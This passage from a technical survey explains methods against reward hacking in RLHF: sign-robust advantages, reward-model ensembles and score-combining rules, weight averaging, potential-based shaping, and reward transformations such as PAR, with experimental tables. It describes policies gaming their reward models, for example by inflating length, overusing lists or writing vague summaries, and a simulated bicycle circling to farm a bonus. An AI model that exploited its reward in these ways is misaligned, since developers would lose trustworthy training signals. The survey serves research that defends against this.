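Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the harm from an inaccurate reward model comes mostly from responses that it scores on the wrong side of the average for their group. They ask how far the reward model's last layer would have to change before a response switched sides. The answer is

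Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the response's features from the group average),

where the features are the numbers that the last layer combines into a score. A small Δ means that the score is close to average or that the response is unusual for its group.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two responses both have an advantage of 1, one at a feature distance of 1 and the other at 4. Their values of Δ are 1 and 0.25, so their adjusted advantages are 0.5 and −1. Training therefore discourages the second response, although the reward model scored it as highly as the first. This is useful if the second response exploits the reward model, but the method would also discourage a good response that was unusual.

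The penalty reverses the reward model's weak preferences first. A response only 0.01 above average, at a distance of 1, gets an adjusted advantage of −0.49. Developers set ε so that the advantage changes sign for a chosen share of the batch, between 10% and 50% in the experiments. The method therefore departs from the reward model's judgments far more than its name suggests.

Ono and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty alone and with their own implementation of BSPO. The figures are win rates against the datasets' reference responses, as judged by the gold model.

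| Task and policy | Before training | KL penalty | BSPO | Sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia-1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia-2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

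Sign robustness did best in five of the six settings. For Pythia-1B, the methods ranked in the same order when an unrelated language model was the judge. But the 39-point gap in the first row mostly reflects when training stopped. The policy with only a KL penalty peaked at 55.8% before collapsing to 21.0%, while sign robustness peaked at 62.1%. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain about six points from the method.

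Sign robustness also doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a very small one (β = 0.001), the gold reward collapsed with or without it.

### Which methods give up the least speed

Sign robustness adds almost no overhead to a training step because it uses features the reward model has already computed. For Pythia-1B, a step took 7.47 seconds with sign robustness, compared with 7.54 with the KL penalty alone and 9.92 with BSPO. Gradient regularization added about 1% overhead in its own experiment. Reference resets add little overhead per step but require more steps.

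Time per step matters less than how much useful progress each step makes. By that measure, gradient regularization has the best evidence as a replacement for KL. It improved on training with no penalty even where a program checked the answers, so its protection didn't reduce learning. Sign robustness takes little extra compute and suits developers who keep a KL penalty, particularly when the reward model is small or has little data, but it is a poor choice if weak preferences matter. BSPO is more faithful because it doesn't change the scores of supported responses, but its steps take about a third longer. The chi-squared penalty has the clearest guarantee, but it covers only distances much shorter than those reinforcement learning normally reaches.

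Neither study compares gradient regularization with sign robustness, so it is uncertain which works better. Their results can't be compared directly either, because their baselines differ too much. Both studies trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR with a KL penalty and the same gold model, but the win rate was 62.2% in one and 21.0% in the other. This gap is larger than the improvement either study reports for its own method on this task.

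## Combining several reward models

The penalties described so far use the scores of a single reward model. Developers can instead train several, called an ensemble, and combine their scores into one. If the models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one model will usually get lower scores from the others. The benefit depends on how different the mistakes are and on the rule for combining the scores.

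### Rules for combining scores

Suppose three reward models score one response 2, 2 and −1, and all three score another response 0.5.

| Rule | Scores 2, 2, −1 | Scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −1 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | −0.41 | 0.5 |

The first response wins under the mean and the median and loses under the other three rules.

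The mean suits errors that are independent and cancel out, but a single model with a very large error can still distort it. The median tolerates errors of any size as long as fewer than half of the models make them. The minimum protects against overrating if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The last two rules treat disagreement as a sign of error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract the variance times a coefficient λ, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation. (The median and minimum also need centered scores.)

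Taking the minimum also penalizes disagreement between the models. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, their minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true score. With ten models it is 1.54 below, so adding models makes the rule stricter even if they are no better than the others.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived most of these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability toward the lower scores in the ensemble but pays a KL penalty of strength β for doing so. The worst case is then

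−β · log(average of exp(−score/β)).

A very large β gives the mean score, and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance of the scores. This simpler expression can be very inaccurate for other distributions. For scores of 2, 2 and −1 at β = 0.25, it gives −3, which is lower than any model's score, while the exact formula gives −0.73.

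### Tests with a simulated gold reward

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter policy had written to 46,000 prompts. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same labels with different random seeds, which changed the output layer's initial weights and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, they randomly flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

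In the first experiment, the 44-million-parameter proxies selected the best of up to 12,500 responses. The ensembles ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than single models without label noise, and up to about 75% higher with it. The gold reward didn't decline when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance. When the scores were averaged, it declined if a quarter of the labels were wrong.

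In PPO, taking the minimum of the models' scores or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward. Four or five models were enough to get most of the benefit.

Training on the mean score also moved the policy toward responses on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it was trained with a variance penalty (λ = 0.1).

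These results give little support to the coefficient that Hahami and colleagues recommend as a default. They set λ to 1/(2β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, though they acknowledge that the two strengths needn't match. With a KL penalty of 0.01, λ would be 50, which is 500 times the value in that PPO run. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, so such a large coefficient would mostly amplify estimation noise.

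The experiment also can't show whether a rule preserves the strength of preferences. After the random flips, every pair has an expected split of 75 to 25, whether the gold model scored the two responses almost equally or far apart. The faithful margin is therefore always 1.10. Random flips don't reproduce habits that many labelers share either, such as favouring long answers.

### Mistakes the models share

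Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. Fine-tuning each one five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source. For the last task, the reward models learned from labels on individual examples instead of comparisons.

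The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed much more on the responses that optimization selected. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.21 according to that model, by 1.96 according to models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and by 1.68 according to models with a different pretraining seed. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary out of 64 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models with the same pretraining seed.

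Pretraining seeds therefore make a more varied ensemble than fine-tuning seeds. The next table shows how often responses selected by ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter models beat the initial policy's responses, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble chose from 64 responses on TL;DR and 32 on helpfulness. Responses selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on TL;DR and 77.9% on helpfulness.

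| Rule | TL;DR, fine-tuning seeds | TL;DR, pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, fine-tuning seeds | Helpfulness, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

The mean did best in every column. The conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller models on TL;DR, where differences between models may have accounted for more of the error. That may also be why the conservative rules did better for Coste and colleagues, whose models were mostly much smaller and trained on noisier labels.

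Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did. The next table shows the larger model's reward on TL;DR after training with a weak KL penalty of 0.01. Ensemble rewards are combined by taking the mean.

| Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
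| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

At the smallest size, all three versions overoptimized. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, they scored between −0.40 and −0.37. Even the most varied ensemble therefore needed a substantial KL penalty when its members were weak.

The evaluating model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using judgments from PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on the preference data. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning.

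The policies' text had flaws that the ensembles missed. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of responses were formatted as lists, and people neither preferred nor avoided them. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. On TL;DR, both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post doubled in length. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

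All the reward models in an ensemble favoured these features, so no rule for combining their scores could have removed the bias. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### What adding models can achieve

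Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging reward models helps, but only up to a point. They assume that the models are independent draws from one training process and that the policy is optimal for their mean reward under a KL penalty. As the number of models n grows, the policy's expected gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The policy trained on the average reward is the right one only if that reward equals the gold reward, meaning that the models' errors cancel out.

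Suppose each reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C either 1.5 too high or 1.5 too low, with equal probability. At β = 1, training on a single model gives an expected gold reward of 0.576 on average. Training on an ensemble of five gives 0.627, and an unlimited number gives 0.642, the same as training on the correct reward. If every model scores C 1.5 too high, an ensemble of any size gives 0.312, which is below the untrained policy's 0.372.

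Real reward models fall between these two cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the overlap by the average correlation ρ between the models' errors. If each model's error has variance σ², the error of the mean of J models has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

At ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The limit for any number of models is 1/ρ, which is 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the mean can overrate the response it selects from K candidates. The bound grows with the square root of log K and with the standard deviation of the mean's error. At ρ = 0.5, the bound is 23% lower with five models than with one, and adding more models can't make it more than 29% lower.

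The expected variance among the models' scores, by contrast, is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

With five models, this disagreement falls from 0.8σ² when the errors are independent to 0.08σ² when ρ = 0.9, while the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.2σ² to 0.92σ². Low disagreement can therefore accompany a large shared error, which a penalty on disagreement does not correct.

More sophisticated statistics on the same scores can't detect an error that all the models share. If every model overrates a response by 1, the scores are the same as if the response were better by 1 and every model had scored it correctly. Detecting the shared error requires an outside standard of quality. If that standard is a single stronger model, its own errors look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge, can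 correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's.

Averaging can also make a reward slower to optimize because it lowers the reward variance. Suppose the faithful part of the reward has a variance of 0.225 and a single model's independent errors add 0.5. Averaging five models cuts the added variance to 0.1, so the total falls from 0.725 to 0.325. The lower bound on training time from Razin and colleagues then rises by 31%. However, much of the single model's extra variance would have moved the policy toward responses it overrated by chance.

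### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores, which produces a single reward model. Averaging parameters normally fails for neural networks trained separately, but it works here because all the models start from the same pretrained network and remain close enough that a blend of two is at least as accurate as the two are on average. The models differ in data order, in settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes in which checkpoint of one supervised training run they started from.

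To a first approximation, averaging reward models' parameters gives the same result as averaging their scores. Ramé and colleagues explain the remaining difference with a simplified two-layer network, in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because both layers need to have learned the feature. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another, the first gets 4.5 times the weight of the second with score averaging and about 20 times with parameter averaging.

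Averaging the models' parameters should suppress features that a run picked up by memorizing wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, averaging parameters reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging scores did, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies. A policy trained against an average of six models beat one trained against the best single model 79.4% of the time. Using ten models delayed the eventual decline in quality but didn't raise the peak. The judge in that comparison was a language model prompted in the same way as the one that labeled the training data, so the test can't reveal the labeler's biases.

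The p² rule assumes that rarely learned features are noise. But a run may also miss a feature people care about because few comparisons depend on it. For example, a warning may matter only for unusual medical questions. Averaging parameters would discount such a feature more than averaging scores. A crude feature that every run learns, such as length, keeps its full weight under both methods. Averaging parameters also discards the separate scores, so developers can no longer see where the models disagree.

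Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF and compared three ways of combining the reward models from successive rounds: taking the mean of their rewards, taking the minimum, and averaging their parameters. The three methods performed similarly, and the mean and the minimum benefited most from larger reward models. Later reward models were trained on responses from later policies, so the models differed in their training data as well as their random seeds.

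### Cheaper ensembles

Other methods keep separate scores but share most of the network. *RewardUQ* compares four of them. One trains several small output networks on top of a frozen language model, and another trains several low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters spread through the network. A third randomly switches off parts of one network and records how its score changes. The fourth has a single linear output layer and uses the training data to calculate the uncertainty in its weights.

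The linear layer did best in most settings but did worse than the small output networks on one dataset. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the language model did well if developers had already tuned it for reward modelling, and poorly if it was a general language model. The comparison measured accuracy and confidence on fixed pairs and didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show which method best resists optimization. All four methods start from one pretrained network, so they lack the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues gained from different pretraining seeds.

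Newer proposals change how training uses uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates a reward model's uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of an interval. It reweights each response's advantage by that uncertainty and reports less reward hacking than ordinary GRPO on three datasets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It treats each policy's log-probability ratio to the reference policy as a reward, centers these rewards, and uses the lowest. Neither method can detect an error that fits the training data well and that all the models share.

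### What the conservative rules do to preferences

In the first table, taking the minimum ranks a response with scores of 2, 2 and −1 below one that all three models score 0.5. Two of the models predict that 82% of people would prefer the first response, and the third predicts 18%, so the average prediction is 61%. The minimum gives a margin of −1.5, which corresponds to only 18% preferring it. That is right if the third model has detected a real flaw. If the model has instead scored an unusual but good response too low, the policy learns to avoid an answer that most people would choose.

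The argument for caution is that optimization favours high-scoring responses, which are more likely to be overrated. But reward models also disagree about good responses that were rare in their training data. Suppose five models score answers A and B correctly on average, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1 for A, which is rarer, and 0.2 for B. The table shows the typical result of each rule.

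| Rule | A | B | Implied preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or median | 1.253 | 0.405 | 70% |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.753 | 0.385 | 59% |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 0.253 | 0.205 | 51% |
| Minimum | 0.090 | 0.172 | 48% |

All the conservative rules understate people's 70 to 30 preference for A, and the minimum reverses it, because they penalize some responses more than others. If the uncertainty were the same for both answers, the minimum would lower both scores by the same amount on average and leave the typical margin unchanged.

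Taking the minimum can help or hurt the policy, depending on which response is uncertain. Suppose that each model in a very large ensemble scores one response 1.5 too high or too low, with equal probability. The minimum then always uses the low score. If the uncertain response is C, the worst one, training at β = 1 gives an expected gold reward of 0.840, better than the 0.642 from the correct reward. If it is A, the result is 0.342, worse than no training. The mean gives 0.642 in both cases. Taking the minimum therefore amounts to assuming that uncertain responses are usually bad, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this often doesn't help when the reward models are large and learn from human labels.

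### Disagreement among models and among people

Two reward models may disagree because there are too few comparisons to determine a score, and more data would fix that. People may also disagree with one another, and more data would only measure that disagreement more precisely. If people split 52 to 48 between two responses and the dataset is large enough, every model in the ensemble learns a margin of about 0.08. The models then agree although people are almost evenly divided, and only the small margin reflects that division.

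Most ensembles consist of models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models disagree mainly where those comparisons don't determine the score, such as on unfamiliar text. Their disagreement doesn't reflect even all the uncertainty due to limited data. If an unrepresentative group of labelers happened to split 80 to 20 between two responses, all the models would learn that split.

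Training each model on a different random sample of the comparisons would reveal more of this uncertainty, but a penalty on disagreement would then be larger for a nearly unanimous preference than for a tie. For a single pair with n comparisons and a split of p to 1 − p, the standard error of the margin is about 1/√(n · p · (1 − p)). With 100 comparisons, that is 0.20 for an even split and 0.46 for a 95 to 5 split.

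The linear output layer in *RewardUQ* separates the two kinds of disagreement most clearly. In the version tested, its uncertainty depends on the features of the responses that people compared, but not on which response they chose. A pair of responses that divides people evenly therefore gets the same uncertainty as a pair on which they all agree, if the comparison data covers the features of both pairs equally well.

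When data are limited, models in an ordinary ensemble can disagree both because people disagreed about the labels and because the models had too little data. Coste and colleagues found that the variance among their models started much higher after they flipped a quarter of the labels. A conservative rule is meant to guard against uncertainty from too little data, but it can therefore penalize a response partly because people disagreed about similar ones.

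*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this second penalty deliberately. It measures disagreement among models and variance among human annotators separately, and reduces the reward for both. The reduction for model disagreement guards against errors where the models lack data, while the reduction for annotator variance discourages divisive answers, including those most people prefer. Developers may want that on some topics, but it replaces the majority's preference with a preference for uncontroversial answers.

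A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons pools the judgments of different groups of people. An ensemble could represent disagreement among them if each model learned from a different group of annotators. Averaging the models' scores would then give each group equal weight, whatever its size, while taking the minimum would score each response by the judgment of the group that liked it least.

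## Reshaping and rescaling the reward

Developers can also keep a single reward model and change its scores before the policy trains on them. Some changes provably leave the best policy unchanged. Others preserve the ranking of responses but alter the gaps between their scores, which can change what the policy learns.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It rewards progress without changing which policy is best, and reward distances such as EPIC and STARC are designed to ignore it. A careless bonus for progress can change the best policy, as Klassen (2016) shows in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a bicycle that has to reach a goal and loses 1 point per step. If each step toward the goal also earns 3 points, a step forward yields +2 and a step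 back −1. The bicycle then gains a point on every round trip and does best by never arriving. In 1998, two researchers gave a simulated bicycle a similar bonus, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues instead add the discounted change in a potential Φ, as described earlier:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal and the discount rate γ is 1, a step forward still yields +2, but a step back now yields −4. A round trip yields −2, just as it did without the bonus.

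The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ γᵗ · [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which no policy can influence. The expected reward of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of all policies, including near-optimal ones, stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this converse needs an assumption about which states can follow one another.

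For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, so a potential could provide feedback after every sentence.

Subtracting a baseline b(x), a constant for each prompt, is also harmless. Its expected contribution to the gradient is b(x) times the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. The subtraction therefore only reduces noise. GRPO uses the average score of the sampled group as its baseline. That average includes the response's own score, but Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this makes little difference. With G responses, the result is (G − 1)/G times what it would be if the average excluded that score, which amounts to a slightly lower learning rate.

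The argument fails if a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, for example through a bonus for differing from the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group average then changes the objective. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus for differing, so the subtraction cancels it. In a group of eight, the bonus keeps 3/7 of its proper weight.

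They tested this on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, using a reward meant to make the policy match the distribution of human answers. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected version, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. Larger groups help only partly. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers, the formula in Gao, Shi and colleagues implies that GRPO with eight samples settles at 85%, 15% and 0%.

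### What the guarantees leave out

These proofs concern the best policy, not how quickly training finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) studies learners that keep a table of estimated future rewards, one for each action in each state. For these learners, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates, so a good potential speeds up learning and a bad one can make it much slower. In some tasks, if the initial estimates are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

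A neural network has no such table, and an update for one state also changes its estimates for others. In PPO, shaping changes the target of the critic, the network that predicts future reward, from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). The potential cancels out of the advantages if the critic is perfect. Otherwise, a rugged potential or a large constant can add errors to the policy's updates, although the best policy is still the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful applications in robotics have used simpler bonuses, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

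### Same order, different policy

A monotone transformation changes the scores but keeps the responses in the same order, so best-of-n still picks the same response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that learning a reward up to a monotone transformation is enough for picking good responses at inference. It isn't enough for training a policy on expected reward.

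If one response scores 8 and another 5, the margin of 3 means people would prefer the first about 95% of the time. The logistic sigmoid σ turns the scores into 0.9997 and 0.9933, which differ by only 0.006. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, training on the original scores multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 20, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by 1.006.

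Applying a sigmoid to the reward before averaging can reverse the order of two policies. A policy whose responses score 8 half the time and 3 the other half averages 5.5, which beats a policy that always scores 5. After the sigmoid, the averages are 0.976 and 0.993, so the second policy wins. This reversal can happen without a KL penalty when the policies mix responses differently.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact account of one such change. Suppose developers want the best of k responses to score as highly as possible on average, subject to a KL penalty. The optimal policy is the one that ordinary training would produce if each score r were first replaced by

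S(r) = k · ∫ F(u)^(k−1) du, with the integral running up to r,

where F(u) is the share of the optimal policy's responses that score at most u. S never reverses the order of two scores. For k = 4, its slope is 4 at the top of the range and 0.5 at the median, so it stretches differences among the best responses and compresses differences among the rest. Two rewards with the same ranking can thus correspond to different goals.

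Replacing a score with its percentile among the reference policy's responses also preserves order. In the A, B, C example, the percentiles are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The gap between A and B is now 0.2 and the gap between B and C is 0.3, although people preferred A to B more strongly than B to C. These gaps equal the reference policy's probabilities of giving A and B, so they don't measure how strongly people preferred one response to another.

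### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from an explicit goal. They want the policy to sample from the reference policy's responses on condition that the response is good, where "good" means that people would prefer it to some chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. Conditioning multiplies each response's probability by this number, while training with a KL penalty at β = 1 multiplies it by the exponential of the reward. The two agree if the reward is

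u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Well below the reference score, u is almost a straight line with slope 1, so the score differences between poor responses are nearly unchanged. Above the reference score, u flattens toward 0. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies them by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that if the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two responses.

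But the underlying Bradley-Terry model implies that people would choose the second response over the first 91% of the time. The transformation therefore assumes that people care much less about this choice than their consistency might suggest. Comparisons alone can't show whether that is right. A stronger argument for the transformation is that a learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish 99% from 99.9%, so the margin the transformation erases may be mostly error.

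Unlike a linear change, the log-sigmoid transformation depends on the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. If A, B and C scored 10 points higher and the developer used r_ref = 0 for every prompt, the transformed scores would lie within 0.00004 of one another, and the policy would learn almost nothing. If they scored 10 points lower, the transformation would barely change their margins. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the constant. In the experiments, the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than raw scores, and centering alone made no difference, as the theory predicts.

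For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores as the reference, estimated from 64 responses. They trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO against reward models of 220 million parameters. At every KL divergence, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Policies trained on the transformed reward also produced fewer needless lists and fewer answers that only told the user to consult a professional.

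If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the log-probability that a response is good in both respects. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each has the same total raw score as one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, but the balanced response is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects. When rewards are combined, the transformation also affects best-of-n, because transforming the scores before adding them can change how the responses rank.

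### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two principles: the reward used in reinforcement learning should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), applies the sigmoid to centered scores and averages over M reference responses to the same prompt:

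r_PAR = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m).

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to one response from the initial policy. PAR therefore trains the policy to outscore the initial policy, with little extra reward for doing so by a wider margin. Training begins where the sigmoid is steepest, because the initial policy's scores are close to the reference scores.

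The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. It compared PAR with ordinary PPO and seven other methods. Three of the seven change the reward model by averaging several models' parameters (WARM), separating quality from length (ODIN) or penalizing squared scores. The other four reshape the reward model's output. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the initial policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by DeepSeek-V3. The last column uses the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

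| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Squared-score penalty | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR did best at the end of the epoch but not at the peak, where all the methods were within about three points of one another. Its lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without length control, which doesn't match the claimed advantage of at least five points over every competitor. Fu and colleagues say that PAR doesn't improve peak performance and that reward hacking may be inevitable if training goes on long enough. PAR gives developers a longer period in which they can stop training without losing much quality. Over two epochs,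 its win rate held up while those of WARM and min-max scaling declined.

Part of this benefit probably comes from the size of the reward rather than the shape of the curve. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so with the KL coefficient fixed at 0.005, PAR makes the penalty at least four times as strong relative to the margins. Min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range, is only a linear rescaling at any given moment, yet it gave most of the same protection. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced hacking. Comparing methods at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did for the log-sigmoid, would show how much the shape itself contributes.

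The theory for PAR doesn't settle this either. One theorem bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², but the experiments used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. Another shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient among rewards whose average is the win probability. This supports using the probability instead of a simulated coin flip, but it assumes that the win probability is the right target.

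The best argument for flattening high scores comes from a calibration test. The reward model's predicted win probability tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8. Above that, the actual win rate fell sharply for most of the methods that reshape scores. High scores were therefore unreliable in this experiment, so compressing them lost little trustworthy information.

The sigmoid compresses low scores as much as high ones, which the calibration test does not justify. With a reference score of 0, responses scoring −5 and −8 also end up only 0.006 apart. If the first contains a clumsy mistake and the second dangerous advice, PAR gives them almost the same reward, whereas the log-sigmoid keeps them nearly 3 apart.

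### Clipping and running normalization

Clipping replaces scores above an upper limit with that limit, and scores below a lower limit with that lower limit, so all responses beyond the same limit get the same reward. Fu and colleagues set the limits one standard deviation above and below the running mean of the scores. These limits rise with the policy's scores, so the reward has no fixed maximum. This may be why clipping failed in their experiment, while capping the reward at a constant helped.

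Subtracting a running mean is harmless for the same reason that subtracting any baseline is. Dividing by a running standard deviation preserves the relative sizes of the margins but changes their balance with the KL penalty. If the spread of scores halves during training, a given margin doubles after normalization, which has the same effect as halving β. Min-max scaling depends on the most extreme scores seen, so one absurd response that widens the range from 6 to 30 shrinks every other margin to a fifth of its size.

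The next table applies these transformations to A, B and C, using the reference policy for all averages. The last two columns convert the new margins back into preferences. The log-sigmoid uses A, at the 85th percentile, as its reference response.

| Reward | Scores for A, B, C | A over B | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.253, 0.405, 0 | 70% | 60% |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.693, −1.204, −1.504 | 62% | 57% |
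| PAR | 0.699, 0.510, 0.414 | 55% | 52% |
| Clipped at one standard deviation | 0.846, 0.405, 0 | 61% | 60% |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 2.643, 0.855, 0 | 86% | 70% |
| Percentile | 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 55% | 57% |

Most of PAR's distortion is a change of scale, although it looks like the largest distortion here. Its two margins are in almost the same proportion as the faithful ones, so reducing β to a little under a quarter would nearly restore the original policy. Clipping and percentiles change the proportion between the margins, which no choice of β can correct.

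### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

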